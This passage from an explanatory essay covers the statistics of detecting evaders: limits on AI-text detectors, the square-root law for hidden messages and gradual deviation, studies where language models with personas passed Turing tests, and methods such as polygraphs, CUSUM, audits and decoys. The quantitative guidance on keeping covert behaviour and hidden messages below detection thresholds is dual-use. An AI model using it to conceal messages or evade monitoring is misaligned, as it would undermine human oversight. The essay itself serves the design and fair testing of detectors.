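A computer can also be the judge. A CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart", is a puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated programs. Visitors might have to read distorted letters or pick out the photographs that contain a bus. The test works only while people can solve the puzzle much more easily than programs can. It also shows only that somebody solved the puzzle, so a program whose owner pays people to solve CAPTCHAs will pass. A banned user will pass too, because the test doesn't check who the person is.

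Researchers have recently tried language models as judges of conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives models 557 pairs of recorded conversations, one with a human and one with an AI, and has them identify which is which. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and GPT models judged answers written by people and by GPT models. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups and judged one another as human or AI. The participants sometimes mistook models for people.

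In the reversed game, a human poses as a machine. The most famous case is the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Its audience saw only chess moves. The pose is much harder in open conversation, because an interrogator can ask for a long multiplication and the human will be slow or make a mistake. A machine posing as a human has an easier task, since it is generally easier to hide an ability than to fake one. The chat program that Wellyanto and colleagues built, for example, waited at least ten seconds before replying and then typed at 40 words a minute.

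### The best possible judge

Take a simplified test in which the judge sees one member's behaviour and has to say whether that member is an evader. The odds are even. The judge is right about half the cases (the evaders) at the true positive rate, and about the other half at one minus the false positive rate, so

accuracy = ½ + (true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2.

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A judge flagging a member is such an event, so the rates at which the judge flags members of the two distributions can't differ by more than TV. The best judge therefore has an accuracy of ½ + TV/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states the same limit in terms of errors as Le Cam's lemma, by which the false positive rate and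 the rate of missed targets add up to at least 1 − TV. A judge reaches this limit by choosing the distribution under which the evidence is more probable.

For example, suppose 50 per cent of innocent members' posts are short replies, 30 per cent are questions and 20 per cent are long essays. For evaders, the figures are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. TV is 0.2, the difference in the probability of an essay. A judge who sees one post does best by flagging essays. This flags 40 per cent of evaders and 20 per cent of innocent members, which gives an accuracy of 60 per cent. More intelligence or training data cannot improve that accuracy if the judge sees only one such post.

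Turing's interrogator has an extra advantage, because one of the two players is certain to be the impostor. The interrogator does best by scoring how suspicious each player looks and picking the one with the higher score. The chance of being right is the probability that an impostor scores higher than an innocent person, which is the AUC. In the example, seeing one post from each player raises the best judge's accuracy from 60 to 63 per cent. This helps explain why the three-player game should be harder for a machine than a test in which the judge talks to it alone.

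### How evidence adds up

A judge who sees many posts can combine them. KL divergence measures the average evidence, in log-likelihood, that one observation gives for telling two distributions apart. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P, Q) = the average, over observations from P, of ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is useful here because it adds up. If each of n independent observations has a KL divergence of k, all of them together have nk. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits TV:

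TV ≤ √(nk/2), so accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(nk/2).

With k = 0.001, a judge who has 100 observations can be right at most 61 per cent of the time. The limit rises to 75 per cent with 500 observations and 100 per cent with 2,000, at which point the inequality no longer limits the judge's accuracy.

When k is 0.001, even 2,000 observations are not enough for certainty. This k is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that comes up heads 52.2 per cent of the time, a slightly weaker bias than the preference for 0 among players in the BIG Bell Test. The best possible judge of whether a coin had this bias or was fair would be right about 59 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, 84 per cent after 2,000 and 99 per cent only after about 11,000. A person with a bias this small is therefore almost undetectable over a few weeks of posting but easy to detect over a long enough record. Unless k is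 exactly zero, "undetectable" is meaningful only for a stated amount of evidence.

### Machine-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this reasoning to detectors of AI-written text. At any threshold, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging that limit over all false positive rates gives

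AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best detector has an AUC of no more than 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The requirement is stricter for accusations of cheating, where false positives do serious harm. A detector can catch 90 per cent of machine-written essays while flagging only 1 per cent of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

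The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is, but Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as language models improve, and they offer two experiments as evidence. In one, they generated artificial text from known probabilities and found that larger neural networks came closer to reproducing those probabilities. In the other, they compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They couldn't estimate the probabilities of whole texts, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order in which the groups occurred. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger. But merging words into groups can hide differences and can't create them, so the true TV could be much greater than these estimates. Newer models are also trained to write in a particular helpful manner, which may be further from ordinary human writing.

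Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector often has more than one text, since a social network account may have hundreds of posts. Unless the human and machine distributions are identical, TV between collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The detector needs on the order of 1/TV² texts, where TV is the distance for single texts, so if a better model halves that distance, the detector needs about four times as many. Their second theorem covers texts that depend on each other, such as sentences on the same topic, and gives a larger number.

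In their experiments, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing the machine text reduced performance by about 15 per cent, but longer passages still helped. When they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed a bell curve, doubling the independent evidence would raise an AUC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so part of the gain may come from how the researchers built or trained on the pairs.

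Both sides can be right because they have different situations in mind. A teacher with one essay can't ask for another hundred written under the same conditions. A forum may be able to wait for more posts, though the returned users in the Wikipedia data typically made only six edits. The reply holds only if all the texts come from the same source. Someone who writes some posts themselves and has a model write the rest provides less evidence per post.

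Measured error rates give a lower bound on the distance between two distributions, because total variation distance (TV) is at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the 2026 tests by Perrone and Romano, the best detector caught 94 per cent of new texts by fairly small language models, with a threshold set for a 1 per cent false positive rate. TV between those texts and human ones was therefore at least about 0.93, so machine text had not become indistinguishable from human text in general. When a model had rewritten human texts, the best detector caught only 31 per cent, which shows that TV was at least 0.30. The true distance could be far greater and another detector might do much better, so a detector's failure does not by itself prove that the texts are indistinguishable.

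### Hidden messages

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a formal definition of undetectable for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material such as photographs. Let P be the distribution of innocent material and Q the distribution of material with a hidden message. The system is ε-secure if the KL divergence between them is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, if ε is 0.02 and the two kinds of material are equally likely, an observer can correctly tell whether there is a hidden message at most 55 per cent of the time.

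The definition doesn't refer to any particular detector, so it covers detection methods nobody has invented yet. It also sets a budget for an evader's whole record. How much an evader can do within that budget depends on how quickly deliberate acts use it up.

Suppose that innocent forum members put half their posts in the politics section, at random. A returned user wants to post there more often to continue a quarrel. They do so deliberately on a small fraction q of occasions and copy innocent members the rest of the time. Their share of politics posts is then ½ + q/2, and the KL divergence per post is about q²/2. Because q is squared, halving the rate of deliberate posts cuts the evidence from each post to a quarter. Over n posts,

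total KL ≈ nq²/2, so TV ≤ q√n/2.

To hold the judge to 75 per cent accuracy, the user has to keep q√n at or below 1. The number of deliberate posts is nq, so the user can make at most √n of them.

| Posts in total | Deliberate posts, judge at most 75% accurate | Deliberate posts, judge at most 55% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Under the square-root law, an evader can do more in total by staying longer, but only at an ever lower rate. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the equivalent for photographs, where four times as many pixels can hide a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a similar law limits people who hide radio transmissions in background noise, and that both laws follow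 from the mathematics of hypothesis testing.

The square-root law depends on its assumptions, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cautions that under others the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. For example, suppose innocent members post in the politics section half the time, at random, and two people agree that a post there means 1 and a post elsewhere means 0. If they first encrypt their message so that it looks like coin tosses, the sender will also post in politics half the time, at random. Every post then carries part of the message, but the choice of section gives the observer no evidence. The returned user can't do the same, because continuing the quarrel requires more posts about politics than an innocent member would write. The square-root law is therefore a better guide to evaders whose purpose changes their behaviour than to people who only want to send a secret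 message.

### Knowing what innocent behaviour looks like

In both cases, the evader has to know how innocent people behave and be able to reproduce it, which is hard. Suppose the returned user believes that innocent members put half their posts in politics, but the true share is 52.2 per cent. Every post the user writes to blend in then provides evidence against them, with a k of 0.001 per post. The best judge would be right 99 per cent of the time after about 11,000 posts, even if the user had never made a deliberate one. The evidence from imitation errors grows in proportion to n, so a patient evader who writes more posts to blend in becomes easier to detect.

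A real evader has to match many features and the relations between them. Someone might copy a group's usual post length and hours of activity but miss that its members write shorter posts late at night. The judge can use that mismatch even though each feature looks normal on its own.

The formulas assume that the judge knows both distributions exactly, but a real forum has to estimate innocent behaviour from past accounts, some of which belong to undiscovered evaders. If its estimate of the politics share could be wrong by three percentage points, a deviation of two points is useless as evidence. Innocent members also differ from one another. In steganography, according to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), the square-root law can't be applied directly to real pictures, because a uniform picture is much less secure than a heavily textured one.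 By analogy, odd behaviour is easier to hide on a forum where members vary widely than on one where they all behave alike.

### Five minutes with a language model

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators judged the AI system to be the human.

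| AI system | Chosen as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With it, GPT-4.5 won most of its games instead of losing most of them, so its success depended on the persona as much as on the model. The ELIZA result shows that the interrogators were paying attention, because if they had been guessing, they would have chosen ELIZA as the human in about half its games.

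GPT-4.5 passed the test, but it was not undetectable in the mathematical sense. Interrogators picked the real human in only 27 per cent of its games, so reversing every verdict would have given 73 per cent accuracy. The conversations therefore contained evidence of who was human, but interrogators tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the two conversations in a game are treated as independent, an accuracy of 73 per cent requires a TV of at least 0.27. An impostor can thus succeed by matching what judges expect of an innocent person, even if those expectations are wrong.

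Interrogators used small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in half. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the other player would react, or tried a known trick for making a language model abandon its instructions, but few did either. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style. Their verdicts were most accurate when the reason they gave was how directly a player dealt with questions, or that the player didn't know something an AI would know. Neither age nor knowledge of language models consistently made people better judges.

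Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, since there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for posing as a human. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. But with so few judges, the true accuracy of those who decided could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, so judges couldn't use length as a clue.

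The judges' mistakes again had a pattern. In 23 rounds they cited one player's colloquial Finnish as a sign that the player was human. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier experiments where people posed as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue. Judges who had learned from those experiments to rely on language would have done worse than chance against this model. A cue can therefore start to indicate the opposite when a new kind of evader appears, and a detector that still relies on it will pick the impostor over the real person.

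### Imitating a friend

Wellyanto and colleagues used a human impostor, as in Turing's original idea, but had the impostor imitate a particular person. They recruited ten groups of three students who knew each other well. In each round, one student questioned the other two in a group chat for up to ten minutes. One of the two behaved naturally, and the other pretended to be that person. The three planned how to handle an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on a skyscraper. Each round had a $10 prize, which the impostor won by fooling the interrogator.

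Interrogators chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent. With so few rounds, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 73 per cent. They were also overconfident, putting the probability that they were right at about 80 per cent on average. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, since it averaged 86 per cent for correct choices and 72 per cent for wrong ones.

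The researchers then used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to impersonate one of themselves. They gave it his autobiography, a personality test, notes on his writing style and access to 434,085 messages from his conversations. His friends and colleagues were the interrogators. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the program over a friend who was imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose the man himself over the program. Both results could easily be due to chance.

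How well the judge knows the person also matters. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a similar study, the Individual Turing Test, in which programs imitating someone fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances. A moderator who has dealt with a banned user for years may notice things that a new moderator would miss, although these students were friends and still did little better than chance.

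### Judging whether someone is lying

There is much more evidence on how well people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. In classifier terms, that is a true positive rate of 47 per cent and a false positive rate of 39 per cent, so an accusation of lying should multiply the odds of a lie by only about 1.2.

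Typically, half the statements in these experiments were lies, but the judges believed 57 per cent of what they heard. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the meta-analysis, taking into account this bias towards belief and the even split between truths and lies. The split affects accuracy even if the judges' ability stays the same. If 90 per cent of statements were true, the same judges would be right 60 per cent of the time.

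Luck can explain why a few people seem to be gifted lie detectors. If each judge hears 16 statements, someone who guesses has a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 12 (75 per cent) right, so more than 900 of 24,000 guessers would score that well. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual scores Bond and DePaulo found were about 75 per cent, no higher than guessing could have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

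Low accuracy among human judges doesn't show that lies are undetectable, because software might find evidence that people overlook. A text detector's failure doesn't show it either. But if software could recognise one kind of lie, as the classifier for fake hotel reviews did, that wouldn't show that it could recognise others.

### What the judge gets for free

Turing's game gives the judge advantages that a moderator may lack. The interrogator knows that one of two particular people is the impostor, and each is equally likely to be. Evaders are usually rare among the people a detector has to examine, and a moderator may have no suspect and no reason to think that an impostor is present.

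The interrogator can also ask questions, which outside the game may be impossible or may warn the suspect. Wellyanto and colleagues had to restrict the questions, because asking "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would make the game trivial. Most detectors only read what people choose to write. The judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* also can't ask questions, since they study a recorded conversation.

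In other respects the game favours the impostor. It lasts a few minutes, and the impostor's only aim is to pass. An interrogator who sees 8 messages, the median in Jones and Bergen's games, has little chance to notice a small, consistent difference. A returned user has to keep up the disguise for as long as the account lasts while also doing what they came back to do. Passing a five-minute test is therefore weak evidence that the same impostor could go undetected through a year of observation.

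## What it takes to detect a person who is evading

A detector can watch people for much longer than Turing's interrogator could, but it has to find a few evaders among thousands of innocent people. The rarer evaders are, the stronger the evidence has to be before an accusation is more likely right than wrong.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily processes while a person answers questions. The US Department of Energy has used it to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, assessed that practice in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an AUC of 0.90.

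| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Spies among those who fail | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

The table's figures are consistent with each other. If the scores of spies and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.90 catches 79 per cent of spies at a threshold that fails 16 per cent of innocent people, and 20 per cent of spies at a threshold that fails 0.39 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a failed test is 5 at the first threshold and about 51 at the second, but the prior odds that a person is a spy are only 1 to 999.

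The council thought an AUC of 0.90 was too much to expect of the polygraph. The median in the laboratory data it analysed was 0.86. At that accuracy, catching eight spies would mean failing about 2,460 innocent employees. Even 0.86 probably overstates how well the polygraph works in screening, because most of the studies used mock crimes, where the liar has one recent act to hide. A screening question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information is vaguer, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer.

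The studies also tested people with no training in countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to influence the result. A person can consciously alter every response the polygraph measures. The council found that some countermeasures apparently work under some laboratory conditions, but nobody knew whether they would fool an examiner trained to look for them. The council worried most about serious spies, who have the strongest incentive to prepare and the resources to do it. If half of the eight spies in the first column learned to pass, the agency would catch four and still fail 1,598 innocent people.

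The council thought that polygraph screening might still deter spies and prompt confessions, because people believe it works. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. If a follow-up investigation recognised 90 per cent of spies and cleared 99 per cent of innocent people, the 8 spies and 1,598 innocent employees who failed the polygraph would be reduced to 7 spies and 16 innocent employees still under suspicion. But the agency would have to investigate all 1,606 people, and the council knew of no test that could check a failed polygraph the way a more accurate second test checks a positive result in medicine.

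Screening fewer people also helps if the agency knows where the spies are likely to be. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later cut the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. If all ten spies in the example were among 2,500 people in sensitive jobs, the same test would catch eight of them and fail about 400 innocent colleagues.

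### Alarms that operators stop believing

Targets are even rarer in network intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considers a small office whose computers log a million records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

If the detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate can be no higher than about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2 per cent are real. The true positive rate matters much less. If it falls from 100 to 70 per cent while the false positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of real alarms falls only from 67 to 58 per cent.

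Axelsson also asks how many false alarms a human operator will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a system well before half its alarms are false. A detector can therefore fail even when it raises the right alarm, because the person on duty has learned to ignore its alarms.

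But an intruder who stays in the network may set off many alarms, and the detector doesn't have to judge each one separately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, arguing that acting on every signal is too costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

### Adding up weak evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard way of combining evidence as it arrives. After each event, such as a forum post, the detector adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero:

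Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(q(xₙ)/p(xₙ))).

Here xₙ is the latest event, p is its probability if the person is innocent, and q is its probability if the person is evading. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose innocent members put half their posts in the politics section, and a returned user puts 57 per cent there. A politics post then adds 0.13 to the total, and any other post subtracts 0.15. After two politics posts, one other post and another politics post, the total is 0.24. An innocent member's total tends to drift down and return to zero, while the returned user's rises by about 0.01 per post on average, which is the KL divergence. Without the reset to zero, a member who behaved innocently for years would build up a large negative total and could misbehave for a long time before the detector flagged them.

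A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the real ones. To keep the mean time between false alarms at T events or more, a threshold of ln T is enough. Since the total rises by the KL divergence per event on average,

delay ≈ ln T ÷ KL.

For one false alarm per million events, ln T is 13.8. The delay is then about 1,400 events if the KL divergence is 0.01, and 14,000 if it is 0.001. A member who posts 50 times a month would take more than two years to reach 1,400 posts and 23 years to reach 14,000.

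Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of T. Going from one false alarm per 100,000 events to one per million lengthens the delay by a fifth. Weak evidence is the bigger problem. The typical returned user on Wikipedia made six edits, so to catch that person in time, each edit would have to add about 2.3 to the total, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. Most edits provide far less. The total also starts again at zero with every new account unless the forum can link that account to the old one through cues that are hard to change.

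Patience helps the evader for the same reason as under the square-root law. In the earlier example of a user who deliberately posts about politics on a fraction q of occasions, the KL divergence is about q²/2 per post. If q is 10 per cent, the forum needs about 2,800 posts to detect the user, who will have made about 280 deliberate posts by then. If the user halves q, the forum needs about 11,000 posts, and the user can make about 550 deliberate ones.

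But the slower user also does half as much harm per thousand posts. If a forum's moderators mainly want to limit abuse in a given month, forcing abusers to slow down may be nearly as good as catching them. A spy may need to hand over only one file, in which case methods that accumulate evidence can work in time only if the spy's preparations also leave evidence.

CUSUM requires an estimate of how evaders behave, and an evader who behaves differently will take longer to detect or may escape detection altogether. Dependence between events also causes errors. If one heated debate leads a member to write 20 politics posts in an evening, counting them as 20 independent pieces of evidence can set off a false alarm.

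### Evaders who count as innocent

A forum can set a sensible threshold only if it knows its error rates, and it can't learn those from just the cases it has solved. Suppose 100 banned users come back with new accounts. Moderators find 50 of them, mostly careless ones. The classifier flags 45 of these 50 but only 5 of the 50 they missed. From its records, the forum would calculate a true positive rate of 90 per cent, but the real rate is 50 per cent.

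Field studies of the polygraph have the same problem. The National Research Council criticised them for lacking an independent way to establish who had lied, and for including cases whose outcome the polygraph had affected. If a suspect fails the test and then confesses, for example, the case counts as a success. If a guilty suspect passes, investigators may look elsewhere and never discover the mistake.

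Random audits can correct the estimate. The forum picks some accounts by lottery, regardless of their scores, and investigates each one thoroughly. In the example, an audit of 1,000 of the 9,950 accounts that count as innocent would find five returned users on average, which suggests about 50 in total. With only five cases, though, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 116. If the audit found none, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. (As a rule of thumb, finding nothing in n random checks leaves room for a share of up to 3/n.)

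The forum can make better use of the same effort by auditing suspicious accounts more often and adjusting for that afterwards. If it audits one in ten accounts with middling scores and one in 100 with low scores, each evader it finds in the middling group represents ten, and each one in the low group represents 100. The audited accounts also give the forum trusted examples for training, which limits the damage from poisoning. However, in an audit of 1,000 accounts, moderators investigate about 995 innocent people and five evaders. Thorough investigations are intrusive, and it may be hard to justify selecting airline passengers or employees for them at random.

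An audit can count only the evaders whom investigators recognise, so a forum also needs to know how good its investigators are. It can have testers open accounts and behave like returned users, without telling the moderators which accounts are theirs. If the system catches 40 of 50 testers, its true positive rate for people like them is about 80 per cent, with a plausible range of 67 to 89. These tests cover the whole detector, including errors caused by tired moderators and lost reports. They can't show how many real evaders there are, and the testers may use only tactics the forum already knows.

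### Decoys

A decoy is something that innocent people have no reason to touch, such as a file of fake passwords on a company's server. Anyone who opens the file becomes a suspect. Detection doesn't require knowing how intruders usually behave or how well they imitate ordinary staff.

A decoy's advantage is its low false positive rate. Suppose one employee in 100,000 opens the file by accident in a year, and each spy has a 20 per cent chance of opening it. Among 10,000 employees with ten spies, the decoy catches two spies on average and casts suspicion on an innocent person only once in ten years. The strict polygraph test also caught two spies, but 39 innocent people failed it.

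In practice, accidents may be more common. A curious employee might open the decoy file, or a backup program might copy it. If one innocent employee in 1,000 touches it, the company will have ten innocent suspects for every two spies. The company can measure this rate before relying on the decoy by investigating what caused each early alarm.

A decoy can't catch a spy who takes only the files their job requires, or one who suspects a trap. Suspicion still helps the defender, because an intruder who has to check whether each file is genuine works more slowly. Decoys can also damage trust if employees learn that their employer is testing them. A forum could set a decoy for automated accounts by adding a link that software finds but readers don't see. A decoy for a banned user would be harder to devise, because that user's interests are probably much like those of other members.

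### Interviews that hold back evidence

An interviewer can also create evidence by getting a suspect to contradict something the interviewer already knows. Suppose a camera filmed a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at a station. If the interviewer reveals the film first, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. *Police officers use of evidence to elicit admissions* notes that revealing evidence early therefore makes guilty and innocent suspects harder to tell apart.

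In the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer first asks for a free account, then asks about the station without mentioning the film. Liars tend to leave incriminating details out of their account and deny them when asked. The interviewer then reveals the evidence in steps. In an example in *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer first says there is information about a recent visit to the station, and only later mentions the camera, the deposit box and the exact time. An innocent visitor has less reason to hide the visit, and so is less likely to contradict the film.

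The technique has done well in experiments. In one, 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. Of those trained in the technique, 85 per cent judged correctly, compared with 56 per cent of the others. With about 41 trainees in each group, the real advantage could plausibly be from 10 to 48 percentage points.

*Interviewing Suspects in Denial* compared two strategic ways of revealing evidence with early disclosure in a study of 88 participants. Both strategic methods produced more contradictions between suspects' statements and the evidence than early disclosure did. The type of interview accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in contradictions left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.13). That is a moderate to large effect for psychology, but it leaves much of the variation between suspects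 unexplained.

Other interviewers look for contradictions without outside evidence. Consistency alone is a poor sign of honesty, because liars often prepare a story and repeat it. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) tried to counter this preparation by interviewing mock suspects again a week later without warning, asking about minor details and demanding quick replies. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) report that liars and truth tellers then differed in consistency and evasiveness, and that statistical software could classify them well. They add that in real use a human, not software, would make the decision.

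Unexpected questions can also expose two people who have agreed on a false story. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs gave less consistent answers than honest pairs to unexpected questions, such as those about the layout of a room, and accuracy in telling them apart ranged from 60 to 80 per cent. Both groups were equally consistent on questions they had expected.

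In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) are sceptical of most methods for recognising lies in speech. One widely used method scores a statement for signs of real experience, such as unexpected complications. Even with an optimistic estimate of its accuracy, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of lies also flags 75 per cent of true statements. Limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of true statements reduces the share of lies caught to below 9 per cent. They consider tactics based on the strategic use of evidence to be the best general advice currently available to practitioners.

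This technique requires independent evidence about the suspect, and each interview takes time and preparation, so it is unsuitable for checking crowds at an airport. It is more useful once something else has identified a suspect. For example, a moderator could ask a new member about earlier accounts before revealing that the member's account shares a device with another one.

A contradiction doesn't prove guilt either, since honest people misremember and evidence can be wrong. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* points out that witnesses make mistakes, and cites research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions. The interviewer should recheck any evidence the suspect disputes. Suspects who know the technique may prepare for it, so the 85 per cent accuracy may not hold for experienced offenders.

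### A fair trial against people who adapt

Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have often done much worse against opponents who could study them and change their approach. A fair trial of a detector therefore needs people who know that it exists, understand roughly how it works and have a good reason to beat it.

The evaders also need a task, because if a forum pays them only for going undetected, they can open an account and never post. It should pay them only if they achieve something a real evader wants, such as continuing a particular quarrel for a month, without being caught. They should get the same feedback as real evaders, who might learn only that the forum has closed their account.

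The innocent participants should do the same kinds of things on the site as the evaders, under the same conditions, so that the classifier can't separate the groups by topic or writing task. Some should have innocent reasons to hide, or be new or eccentric, because a detector is most likely to flag such people wrongly.

The organisers should choose the evaders at random, and the moderators shouldn't know who is in which group. It also helps to tell only half the evaders how the detector works. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 uninformed evaders and 35 of 100 informed ones. The difference of 45 percentage points estimates how much the detector relies on secrecy, and the 35 per cent rate better predicts its performance once its methods are known. The organisers should also report results for each tactic, since a tactic that reliably works can spread among evaders.

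The forum should fix the threshold before the trial, because choosing it afterwards makes any detector look better than it is. It can then update the detector and let the same evaders try again. If the detector's performance falls with each round, the updates aren't keeping up with the evaders. Several rounds would reveal more than a single round, but people who take part repeatedly become more skilled than most real evaders.

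Tests of human judges need similar care. Brennen and Magnussen warn that judges who assess many statements in one experiment learn what is typical of that set, which a police officer with one suspect can't do. They suggest counting only each judge's first decision. Ideally, an outside organisation with no stake in the method should run the trial, as the National Research Council recommended for much of the research on lie detection.

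The number of innocent participants limits how low a false positive rate the trial can establish. Even if the detector wrongly flags none of 3,000 people, its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the level in Axelsson's example, would take about 300,000 innocent participants. For very rare targets, organisers may have to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic and use the trial mainly to estimate the true positive rate.

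No trial can fully reproduce the stakes of real evasion. A volunteer who might lose a payment has less at stake than a spy who might go to prison, and the council made the same criticism of laboratory research on the polygraph. Greater fear could make real evaders easier to detect, but they might also prepare more carefully.

### Behaviour detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran one of the largest programmes for recognising dangerous people by their behaviour, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2013) that SPOT had cost about $900 million since 2007 and employed about 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

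The officers worked much like a classifier. They watched each passenger, usually for less than 30 seconds, for any of 94 listed signs of stress, fear or deception, and added up points. Passengers who scored above one threshold were searched while officers chatted with them and checked their documents. If their behaviour scored above a higher threshold, or the officers found something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

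GAO analysed two years of data from 49 airports, in which officers selected about 61,000 passengers. The officers referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of those selected. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, outstanding warrants, immigration status and false documents. An arrest on an outstanding warrant doesn't show that the officers recognised someone who intended to attack an aircraft. TSA officials also said other agencies rarely told them how terrorism investigations ended.

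The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which TSA is part, had tried to test the programme properly. At 43 airports, it compared 23,265 passengers selected by behaviour with 71,589 selected at random, and found that selecting by behaviour was much better at identifying high-risk passengers, such as those with forged documents. Random selection was a sensible comparison because it can show how common such passengers are. But the officers knew which passengers were in which group and could have searched them differently. Some chose "random" passengers by calling out numbers that came to mind, and some airports left out passengers whom they thought it unreasonable to search. Leaving out low-risk people would make the random group look more dangerous and so understate the programme's advantage, while officers' knowledge of the groups could overstate it.

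DHS had also reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with high-risk passengers. GAO repeated the analysis on the full data and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were associated with low-risk passengers. A sign could be in both groups because there were several measures of risk. GAO considered the data too unreliable to establish whether the signs worked.

It also described a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to need further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar appearance. They concluded that the original difference was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

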